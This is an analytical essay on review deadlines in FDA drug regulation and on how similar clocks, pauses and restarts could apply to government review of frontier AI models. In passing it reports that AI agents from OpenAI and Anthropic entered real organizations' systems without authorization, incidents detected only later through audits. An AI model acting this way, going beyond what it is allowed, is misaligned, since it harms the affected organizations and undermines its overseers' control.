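While Kelsey was asking questions, the company gave thalidomide tablets to more than a thousand American doctors as an experiment, which did not require the FDA's permission. *Certified Safe* attributes 17 abnormal births in the United States to the drug.

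A company must now apply to the FDA before it tests a new drug on people. Under 21 C.F.R. 312.40, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the FDA agrees, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. A hold is an order to delay a trial or to stop one already under way. The FDA can impose one if, for example, the trial would expose participants to an unreasonable risk or the application has too little information to judge the risk.

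The FDA's silence allows a trial to begin only if the agency has not put it on hold. After a hold, the agency has 30 days to respond once the company has answered all of its concerns, but the trial cannot begin until the agency lifts the hold, even if that deadline passes.

The more lenient default makes sense for trials because they involve far fewer people than a public launch. Participants have consented, doctors monitor them, and the company can stop giving them the drug. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction by letting some field tests go ahead after 30 days without an answer.

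### Ten months, or six for priority drugs

To sell the drug, the company files a new drug application with its trial results. In 1962, Congress gave the FDA 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing on a refusal, but the statute sets no consequence for missing the deadline. The deadline had little effect on its own, and the average review took 33 months in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

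The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 gave the FDA a financial reason to review drugs faster. Companies began to pay for reviews, and the FDA agreed to decide on 90% of applications by set deadlines. The fee rose from $100,000 per application in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians. If the agency missed its goals, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff when Congress next renewed the fees.

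The goal is now ten months for standard reviews and six for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these months begin after a 60-day filing period, so the full review takes about 12 months, or 8 for priority drugs. The filing period generally starts only when the application is complete. Some companies may submit the application in sections, which *Investigating the Food and Drug Administration Biotherapeutics Review and Approval Process* calls rolling review. Officials can start reading the early sections, but the goal date still depends on when the last one arrives.

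Missing a goal does not approve the drug. No law requires the FDA to meet these goals, and in 2008 the agency itself began to relax its adherence to them. Several events can also change the date:

| Event | Effect on the goal date |
|---|---|
| Refusal to file, within 60 days | The review ends, and a new filing starts a new clock |
| Information request | None by itself |
| Major amendment | The FDA may add three months, once in the first review cycle |
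| Complete response letter | The cycle ends, and a resubmission gets a new goal of two or six months |

The FDA can refuse to file an application that lacks required contents or is too incomplete to review. A company that disagrees can ask for a meeting and then insist that the FDA file the application anyway. Few companies do, since the same officials would then review an application they have already called inadequate.

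A major amendment is a large addition to the application, such as a new study or a substantial reanalysis, often submitted in answer to the FDA's questions. In January 2021, Biogen announced that its response to an information request had moved the goal date for its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm from March 7 to June 7. The FDA approved the drug on June 7. The extension is the same length whether the company took a week or three months to answer, so it neither pauses the review clock nor fully restarts it.

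The FDA sends a complete response letter when it will not approve an application in its present form. The letter lists the problems and counts as a decision toward the goal. The company can fix the problems and resubmit, and the FDA then aims to decide within two months if the changes are minor or six if they are substantial.

Suppose a company applies on January 4, 2027, for a standard review of a drug with a new active ingredient. The filing period ends on March 5, which makes the goal date January 5, 2028. A major amendment moves the goal date to April 5. On that day the FDA sends a complete response letter, and the company takes three months to prepare a substantial resubmission, which sets a new goal date of January 5, 2029. By then the company has waited two years, even though the FDA has met every goal.

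### Stopping the clock in Europe

The European Medicines Agency's scientific committee has 210 days to give an opinion on a valid application, but the clock stops while the company answers the committee's questions. The committee normally sends a first list of questions on day 120 and may send another on day 180. If the committee gives no opinion, the drug is not approved by default. After a favorable opinion, the European Commission makes the final decision, usually within 67 days.

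If the company takes 100 days to answer the first list and there is no second, the opinion is due 310 days after the review began. The advertised 210 days exclude the time when the clock is stopped, as do EPA's 90 days for chemicals. If the FDA made the same request, its goal date would not change unless the answer amounted to a major amendment.

### Approvals just before the deadline

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the New England Journal of Medicine with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. To study whether the 1992 goals made drug approvals less safe, they compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They checked which drugs later had serious safety problems, meaning that the manufacturer withdrew the drug or its label gained a "black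 box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

The original figures were 14% for drugs approved near the deadline and 3% for the others. The FDA found errors in the data, and Carpenter admitted that he and his colleagues had omitted "four or five" black box warnings. He also said the FDA's own records had missed many. For drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, the corrected figures were 15% of the 88 approved near the deadline and 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The correction left the rate for drugs approved near the deadline at three times the rate for the others, down from nearly five times.

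Only about 13 drugs in the near-deadline group and 11 in the comparison group had such problems. If four of those 13 had belonged in the comparison group instead, the rates would have been roughly 11% and 7%, so the dispute over a few missing warnings mattered a great deal.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) extended the study, first by examining when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Their published ratios for priority drugs before and after the 1992 law are reciprocals of each other, so they appear to compare the same month of review in the two periods. On that reading, a priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about 17 times as likely to be approved that month as it would have been before the law. The ratio fell to about 1.5 in the eighth month, then rose to almost ten in the ninth,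 perhaps because a major amendment moves a six-month goal to nine months.

Standard drugs provide a better test because the FDA's review goal for them changed. When the goal was 12 months, approvals peaked in month 12. After the FDA moved to a ten-month goal in 1997, the peak moved to month ten. That shift would be hard to explain without the deadline.

The safety analysis covered 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. The odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Drugs approved near the deadline also had more safety alerts. Manufacturers discontinued some doses or forms of these drugs more often, but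 that difference was not statistically significant.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers run short of time for the last tasks, such as writing the label and consulting outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors described a last-minute rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. Weaker evidence suggests that committees were especially rare for drugs approved just before the deadline, since this was significant in only one of two statistical models.

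### Whether the deadlines caused the safety problems

The FDA disputed the findings. *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment on the 2012 article by the FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, found several clear errors in the data and faulted the analysis for omitting obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and accounting for such factors, the economists found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and later safety problems. The FDA has an interest in defending its approvals, but its economists may still be right about the data. However, because so few drugs have serious problems, the lack of a significant result is only weak evidence that deadlines are safe.

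The main difficulty is that the FDA does not choose approval dates at random. It can approve an easy drug early, while a drug with a worrying side effect may take until the last week before the deadline. The second drug would be more likely to cause problems later even if its reviewers had not rushed. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience, and matched similar drugs. Neither method can account for a worry that reviewers had but the data do not record.

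The two sides also seem to have counted deadlines differently. In 2008 an FDA deputy director, Douglas Throckmorton, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. But only 28% of the drugs in the corrected 2008 figures were approved in that period. Later review cycles may explain much of the gap. The 2012 study counted months from a drug's first submission, so a drug that received a complete response letter and won approval on its second deadline could fall into the comparison group. If so, the study partly compared drugs that passed on the first attempt with drugs the FDA had sent back for more work. The extra evidence, rather than less pressure on reviewers, could have made the sent-back drugs safer.

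A supplementary test addresses part of this problem by comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved in the same months of review before 1992, when the user-fee goals did not exist. The results again suggested that the later drugs had more problems. But drug safety monitoring improved over those decades, so some of the difference may come from better detection.

There is strong evidence that deadlines changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. They plausibly also made some approvals less safe, but the studies don't establish this, and the size of any effect is very uncertain. The studies also don't show that the 1992 law did more harm than good. Median approval times fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 within two years of the law, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, and patients benefit from getting a useful drug a year earlier. The fees also paid for more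 reviewers, so the deadlines don't account for all of the speedup.

Faster reviews may also be followed by more safety problems because of which drugs get them. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites a finding that priority drugs were twice as likely as standard ones to need label changes after approval. But the median health gain was equivalent to about two months of life in full health for priority drugs, compared with less than three days for standard ones. A more useful drug can be worth approving even if doctors know less about its risks.

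### Reviews in one to two months

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, launched a pilot program with much shorter review goals. A company with a national priority voucher could expect a decision one to two months after completing its application. Eligibility depended on five national priorities, and companies could not sell or transfer the vouchers (McGovern 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). Recipients also got rolling review and more frequent contact with the FDA, and a council of officials from different disciplines considered their applications.

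By mid-November 2026 the FDA had awarded vouchers for 22 drugs and approved 12 of them. It is not clear from those totals how many reviews met the target. It is also much too early to judge safety, because serious side effects can take years to emerge. Even if the 15% rate from Carpenter's corrected study applied, only about two of the 12 drugs would be expected to have serious safety problems.

Peter Stein, who once ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, a report from an industry conference. His objection is reasonable if the usual reviews need most of their ten months. But much of a normal review is spent waiting for other work to finish, and a small program can have its applications reviewed first. That would speed up 12 drugs without showing that the FDA could review every drug so quickly, and the others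 might have to wait longer.

The program appears to have stalled after Makary left in May. Reuters reported on November 12 that companies could still apply but that new applications were not advancing, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. The FDA had awarded no vouchers since his departure, and the council of political appointees had become inactive. Five of the 12 approvals came after he left, and the council did not examine the two most recent. An FDA spokesperson said that work under the pilot continued and that staff would still meet their commitments on faster reviews.

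Nine drugs with vouchers may now go back to standard reviews, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*. If the FDA has approved 12 of the 22 drugs, ten should remain, one more than the article reports. The FDA may have refused the tenth, or the company may have withdrawn it.

Compass Pathways is an example of the risk for applicants. The company completed its application for a psilocybin treatment for depression three days before the Reuters report and was planning an American launch in the first half of 2027. With the voucher, the FDA would aim to decide by about January 9. An ordinary priority review would run until about July, and a standard one until around November. Compass has no legal right to the January date, and its drug would not be deemed approved if the FDA missed it. The FDA created the voucher program on its own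 and can end it the same way, so the faster goal is of little use for planning a launch if it depends on who runs the agency.

### Applying the drug model to frontier AI

*Certified Safe* borrows from the FDA but takes most of its structure from the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of new aircraft designs. Under its process, a developer must obtain approval at each stage before moving to the next, rather than go through a single review of the finished model.

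Before training, the developer would describe the model, estimate how its capabilities will progress and give a timeline. Training would then need the regulator's authorization. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on requirements for release and on experiments to show that the model meets them. The developer would run the experiments after training, and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer may deploy it and what safety measures the developer must maintain.

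This arrangement could shorten the final review considerably, because the developer would know the tests in advance and the regulator would already understand the model. But the time might just move to an earlier stage. If the two sides cannot agree on the requirements by the time training ends, release has to wait, and a deadline for the final review alone would not help. European merger control has the same weakness in its talks before notification. *Certified Safe* suggests that an initial system might require approval only before release, and add approval before training if the theft of models becomes a greater danger.

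It also expects relatively few applications, since only the largest training runs would need approval. This would help the regulator move quickly, but the number could grow as training becomes more efficient. *Certified Safe* mentions a late-2023 model with 7 billion parameters that outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A threshold based on computation could therefore miss a small but dangerous model. Lowering the threshold to catch such models might bring in more applications than the regulator could handle.

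The most serious problem is knowing what to test. A drug company generally has to show that a particular product is safe and effective for a particular use. Nobody has an equally clear list of what a frontier model must be unable to do, or experiments that reliably prove it can't do those things. *Certified Safe* acknowledges both gaps and, on the difficulty of listing the requirements, cites *An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Carpenter wrote with Carson Ezell.

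A developer can also secretly use an unapproved model for its own work, whereas a drug company makes little money from a drug it cannot sell. Drug companies usually recall dangerous products voluntarily to protect their finances and reputation. *Certified Safe* questions whether AI developers would have the same incentive, since they may benefit from keeping an unsafe model in use.

The FDA's ten months are also a poor guide to how long a model review should take. In that time, the agency examines evidence that a company has spent years collecting in trials, and the drug stays the same throughout. A frontier developer has no comparable file ready when training ends, and ten months is a long time to hold back a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra later that year, so a ten-month review of GPT-5.6 would have ended after its successor was available.

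The 30-day rule for trials might be easier to copy. A law could let a developer give a model to a limited group of testers if the regulator did not object within 30 days, but require explicit approval for a public release. However, a trial sponsor can stop treating its participants, and the drug does not affect people outside the trial. A model that attacks computers or helps a tester design a weapon could harm people who never agreed to take part, even if only a few testers have access. The 30-day rule would therefore suit supervised testing on the developer's own systems better than giving testers the weights.

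## How a developer or a reviewer could set a model's clearance date

A law can fix the number of days for a review, but the end date also depends on what the developer and the reviewer do. The table compares the regimes most relevant to frontier models. Its restart column includes any new period that begins when an applicant refiles.

| Regime | Clock starts | Pause | Restart | If time runs out | Who can move the date |
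|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Senate bill, 90 days | office accepts the notice | none | a new 90 days if the developer requests a second review after a ban | no stated result | the office, by delaying acceptance |
| June 2026 order, up to 30 days | counted back from the partner release | none | none | developer may release | the developer; officials can only ask |
| FRONTIER Act provisional order, up to 45 days | developer receives the order | none | none | order lapses | the Secretary, by issuing a final order |
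| EU field tests, 30 days | probably on submission | none | none | test approved, if national law provides for tacit approval | the authority, arguably by sending any answer |
| Chinese chatbot filing | no fixed period | none | new filing after a refusal | service must wait | the regulator |
| American mergers, 30 days | agencies receive the filings | none | once, for 30 days after the companies answer a second request | companies may close the deal | the agency, by asking; the companies, by how fast they answer |
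| EU mergers, 25 then 90 working days | working day after a complete notification | if a company fails to answer properly | none | deal approved | the Commission, if a company is at fault; the companies, by offering remedies |
| Water certification, up to one year | state receives the request | none | refiling, which some courts accept | state loses its power to block | the state, by refusing without prejudice; the applicant, by refiling |
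| Foreign investment, 45 plus 45 days | committee accepts the notice | if government funding lapses | withdrawal and refiling | no clearance | the committee and the companies together |
| New chemicals, 90 days | EPA receives the notice | if the company agrees | none | company waits and gets its fee back | EPA and the company together |
| New drugs, 10 or 6 months | usually after a 60-day filing period | none | resubmission after a complete response letter | drug stays unapproved | the FDA; the company, through a major amendment |
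| Drug trials, 30 days | FDA receives the application | none | none | trial may begin | the FDA, by ordering a hold |

Under every regime here, someone can move the clearance date. Delay is hardest to see in chemical and foreign investment reviews, where the applicant and the reviewer agree to it and the official record rarely shows a missed deadline.

### One filing, four dates

Suppose a law gives the reviewer 90 days. A developer files on March 1, 2027, and the reviewer accepts the filing on March 15. On April 24, 40 days after acceptance, the reviewer asks for more test results. The developer delivers them 25 days later, on May 19, and hears nothing more.

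| Rule | Deadline | Days left after the answer | Second deadline, if silence refuses and the developer refiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs from filing, no pause | May 30 | 11 | August 28 |
| Runs from acceptance, no pause | June 13 | 25 | September 25 |
| Runs from acceptance, request pauses it | July 8 | 50 | October 20 |
| Runs from acceptance, request restarts it | August 17 | 90 | November 29 |

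If silence counts as approval, the developer may release the model on the date in the second column. It did the same things on the same days under all four rules, yet its clearance date varies by 79 days. The reviewer's position varies just as much. Eleven days may be enough to read a set of results but probably not to repeat the tests. (May 30 and June 13 are both Sundays, so the law should also specify whether the deadline moves to the next working day.)

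If silence counts as a refusal, the model is refused on the same four dates instead of cleared. The dates in the last column hold if the developer refiles on the day of the refusal, acceptance again takes two weeks where that affects the date, and the reviewer asks no more questions. Under this rule, a reviewer can keep the model off the market by doing nothing, so it doesn't need to restart the clock. A restart would still hurt the developer by delaying a refusal it could appeal. The developer gains nothing by answering late, because the model is refused if the reviewer doesn't read the answer in time.

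A silent refusal is hard to appeal because the reviewer has given no reasons for a court to examine. A statute could require the reviewer to explain the refusal within, say, two weeks. Under the 2024 Senate bill, which set no default outcome, the developer would only have had grounds to sue over the delay if June 13 had passed without a decision.

### What a developer can do

No frontier developer has yet submitted a model under a binding U.S. review deadline, so the claim that developers would use the following tactics is an inference from older areas of regulation.

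If the review deadline runs from the filing date, a developer gains by filing before the model is ready. If training ends on May 1, filing on March 1 saves two months, unless the reviewer rejects the filing. In the Millennium Pipeline case, for example, the court held that even an incomplete request started New York's one-year deadline. Early filing is riskier for a model than for a pipeline, because tests in March could miss something the finished model can do. *Certified Safe* describes abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models improve. A law could remove the incentive to file early by starting the clock when the last part of the filing arrives, as the FDA does in a rolling review.

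A developer can also save time by giving an incomplete answer. If the reviewer asked about cyberattacks, the developer might send average scores and leave out the transcripts that show what the model did. The reviewer would then have to accept the answer or use more of its review period to ask again. Merger law has the same problem, as the Amedisys settlement shows.

Sending too much information can work just as well. American merger investigators may receive millions of documents and have 30 days to read them. An AI developer could produce a similar volume. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and eventually identified four incidents in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. A reviewer that received all of those transcripts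 on May 19 would have little chance of finding the four incidents by May 30 without good search software. But if a large delivery contains errors, the reviewer may stop the clock, as the European Commission did with Omya.

Slow answers use up the reviewer's time if a request for information does not pause the clock. Millennium finished answering New York's questions about nine months after the state received its application, which left the state less than three months of its one-year limit. The company may simply have needed that long to answer. In the invented example, a developer that answered on June 11 would leave the reviewer two days to decide. The foreign investment committee guards against this by rejecting notices from companies that miss its short deadline for answers.

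A developer could also file several models at once and hope that the reviewer lacks the staff to examine them all. No case in the older fields clearly shows an applicant doing this on purpose. The nearest evidence comes from chemical review, where EPA let most notices through without a finding until Congress reversed the default in 2016. The tactic would fail where a reviewer's silence does not count as approval, because a backlog then helps the reviewer, as it helped the FDA in *In re Barr Laboratories*. A law could limit the tactic by treating versions of the same underlying model, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as one filing.

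### What a reviewer can do

Two AI cases provide a little evidence about how reviewers behave. Chinese officials rejected a Hangzhou company's first application for reasons the company never understood, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because the American government asked it to. Neither reviewer faced a binding deadline, so any claim about how a reviewer would behave under one is also an inference.

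A reviewer's simplest tactic is to withhold acceptance. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. New York tried something similar with Millennium and lost, because the Clean Water Act starts the clock when the agency receives the application. A developer could not have made that argument under the 2024 Senate bill, because its official text counts the 90 days from acceptance and gives the office no deadline for accepting. The developer would have had to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to act "within a reasonable time", as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) explains. In the example, each extra week before acceptance postpones the June and July deadlines by a week. The August deadline runs from the developer's answer, so it would move only if that answer came later.

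If a request restarts the clock, the reviewer gains the most time by asking at the last moment. Suppose the reviewer had made its request on June 12, the day before the deadline, and the developer had again taken 25 days to answer. The new deadline would be October 5. If the request only paused the clock, the deadline would still be July 8, but the reviewer would have only one day to consider the answer. A pause therefore gives the reviewer a reason to ask early, which also suits the developer.

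Repeated requests can be expensive even when each one is reasonable. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), a case study of nuclear licensing, reports that the review of NuScale's reactor involved 4,000 formal information requests and cost $500 million. It identifies the formal exchanges between company and agency as the problem, rather than inefficient work inside the agency. A presidential order of May 2025 called for an 18-month limit on reviews of new reactors. Such a limit caps the total delay but not the number of questions, and a reviewer still waiting for answers near the deadline may refuse approval.

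A reviewer can also suggest that the developer withdraw and refile. PacifiCorp withdrew and refiled every year before the *Hoopa Valley* ruling, and Nippon Steel did so once, shortly before the 2024 election. If the developer in the example withdrew and refiled on June 10 and acceptance again took two weeks, the new deadline would be September 22. A developer that expected a refusal on June 13 would probably agree.

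### What is different about models

A drug stays the same during its review, but a developer may keep adjusting a model until its release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model can change significantly in 20 business days, so that evaluators test a version too different from the one released. A review law therefore has to specify which changes restart the review period, but the 2024 Senate bill did not do so.

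The simplest rule would restart the clock after any change to the model's weights. It would be easy to enforce, because the developer could register a digital fingerprint of the file, which even a tiny change would alter. But it would penalize developers for fixing faults. Suppose the reviewer finds on day 60 that the model will help plan a cyberattack. Even if the developer fixed the fault the same day, the restart would move the deadline from June 13 to August 12, so the developer might prefer to argue that the fault was harmless.

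A fingerprint would also miss changes outside the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that the software that connects a model to its tools and gives it instructions can significantly affect what the model can do. A threshold based on training computation would also miss some changes. De Mooy notes that fine-tuning and other inexpensive steps after the main training run can change a model's abilities without crossing the threshold.

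A better rule would depend on the effect of the change. A new safety filter, such as the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5, would need a quick check but no new review period. A developer that trained the model further or gave it new tools would rerun an agreed set of tests, and the review period would restart only if the tests showed a clear rise in dangerous capabilities. For doubtful cases, the law could add a fixed number of days, as the FDA does for a major amendment, though the FDA's three months would be too long for most model updates. Someone would still have to classify each change, and both the developer and the reviewer would have a stake in the decision.

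Models also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 49 days apart in 2026. If a 90-day review clock had applied and OpenAI had filed each model when it was ready, GPT-5.5 would already have been under review for 41 days when GPT-5.4 was cleared. A restart can therefore make a release commercially pointless even if the reviewer never refuses it. The developer might respond by skipping every second model, or by presenting the new one as an amendment to the old filing. The rule on changes would then determine whether the new model gets its own review.

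The developer also holds most of the evidence. Charnock and colleagues sort it into information about training data, the company's deployment plans, its own test results and its safety measures. An outsider that can only send the model questions and read its answers sees none of this directly, and may not know what to request. Developers sometimes provide a short assurance instead of the material. OpenAI told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The assurance helps a little, but METR could not check it without seeing those results.

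A fixed list of what every filing must contain would reduce the need for later requests. EPA's new rule for water certifications takes this approach. For models, the list might include full reports of internal tests, among them tests with the safeguards switched off. The list would go out of date as testing improves, so the reviewer would need to revise it regularly, but not in the middle of a review.

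### How long an evaluation takes

No government evaluator appears to have published how long it needed to evaluate a model in 2026. The closest figures concern how much time developers give evaluators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The outside evaluators of Sonnet 4.5 included the British government's AI Security Institute.

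With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find obvious problems but lack time to design new tests or rerun ones that failed. On these figures, 90 days should be enough for a proper evaluation and a second one after a repair. Evaluators may need longer for newer models that can work on a task for many hours. In the example, the reviewer would have 20 business days after the developer's answer only if the request paused or restarted the clock.

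Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The second figure would supply the missing data on review times if developers counted honestly, but they could shorten it by narrowing the review. The proposal therefore has an independent supervisor keep both records and a separate independent body define in advance what counts as a completed review. Its main weakness is that a review can finish on time and still be wrong, as Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge.

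Congress could start with a generous deadline, even without perfect figures, and shorten it in steps. A federal court did this in the 1970s for Social Security hearings, when applicants were waiting an average of 195 days nationwide. It ordered the agency to cut the longest wait to 180 days by July 1977 and to 150 by the end of that year, according to *Time Limits on Agency Actions* (1978), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure.

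### Remedies and their costs

Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that deadlines set by Congress generally speed up agency action, but only modestly. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, cites figures from that study showing that agencies finished regulations with a deadline an average of 386 days late, and the more significant ones an average of 508 days late. Writing a regulation usually involves public comment and can take years, so these averages are a poor guide to how late a decision on a single model would be.

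Gersen and O'Connell's warning about side effects applies more directly. They argue that a deadline moves staff away from work without one and can lower the quality of the decisions it speeds up. An AI office with a few dozen specialists might take them off monitoring released models to meet a review deadline. Drugs approved near their deadlines have had a higher rate of safety problems, which is consistent with the concern about quality but does not prove it.

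#### One request only

If the law in the example copied the American second request, the deadline would be June 18, 30 days after the developer's answer, instead of August 17. The reviewer could not keep restarting the clock, but it would have a strong reason to ask for everything at once. It could not foresee every question, since one test of a model often leads to another. A law could allow follow-up questions without letting them move the deadline.

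#### A cap on paused days

A cap would limit how long the clock can stop in total, however many requests the reviewer makes. A 30-day cap would not affect the pause in the example. But if the developer took 60 days to answer, the answer would arrive on June 23 and the deadline would fall on July 13, leaving the reviewer 20 days instead of the 50 it would have had without a cap. A developer could therefore shorten the review by answering slowly. To prevent this, the reviewer would need the power to refuse an application if the answer is still missing when the cap runs out.

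#### Published reasons

An agency that must publicly explain an extension may decide it doesn't need one. It may also find another way to delay, as EPA did by getting companies to suspend their own chemical reviews. The duty to explain should therefore also cover delays the developer agrees to. De Mooy proposes a public log of waivers and extensions for cases where the reviewer fails to report on time. For model reviews generally, a log could give the dates and a broad reason, such as "missing test results". More detail might reveal to attackers where a model is dangerous. Logging every pause would take staff very little time, though many of the reasons would probably be boilerplate.

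#### Limited release after silence

If the reviewer did not respond by the deadline, the developer could be allowed a limited release but would still need a decision before a public one. The FDA's rules are similar, in that a drug trial can begin if the agency does not respond, but a sale needs its approval. In the example with a pause, the developer could open the model on July 8 to a fixed number of vetted organizations, running it on the developer's own servers and logging its use. This would give the developer some revenue and the reviewer some evidence from real use.

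*Statutory Hammers* (2026), an essay in a Harvard law journal, recommends strong default rules that take effect when an agency fails to act in time, partly because they change the incentives of companies and judges as well as agencies. A limited release would be a fairly mild default. Neither side would get everything it wants, so both would have some reason to keep working toward a decision.

Even a few users could do harm with a dangerous model, and somebody has to choose them. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organizations had early access to models under the administration's informal process, with no published criteria for choosing the organizations. A reviewer under little pressure might also leave a model in limited release indefinitely, so the law would need a second deadline for public release.

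#### Escalation to a named official

After a missed deadline, the case could go to a designated senior official, who would have perhaps ten days to make and sign a decision. ACUS describes managers using deadlines similarly, because a missed one alerts them to a problem while they can still correct it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that safety concerns inside a developer go first to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

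Escalation makes it harder for a reviewer to delay without anyone taking responsibility. But a senior official has less time to study the model than the staff who missed the deadline, and more reason to think about politics. Leaving the decision to the President did not keep electoral politics out of the Nippon Steel case. A possible safeguard is to require the staff's technical findings to accompany the official's decision, with any classified parts removed.

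Wu suggests rewarding agencies instead of penalizing them, for example by having courts review a regulation less strictly if the agency issues it on time. Wu recommends this where speed matters and the agency is short of staff, and accepts that weaker court review may lead to worse decisions. In model reviews, this could leave a developer with little recourse against a refusal that the reviewer rushed out on the last day.

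#### Power to act after clearance

Evaluators may not understand a warning sign until the review is over. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. With a similar two-month lag, a reviewer in the example who noticed something odd on April 24 would not understand it until late June. By then, the model would have been cleared under both rules without a pause, and the reviewer would need a way to restrict a model it had already cleared.

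This power makes clearance less valuable. A customer that builds a product on a cleared model could lose access to it, as Fable's users did in June. A reviewer may also examine models less carefully if it can always reverse its decision. Congress could limit both problems by requiring new evidence and a short deadline for court review. A later order would achieve little once the public has downloaded a model's weights, which is a good reason not to treat a reviewer's silence as approval to release them.
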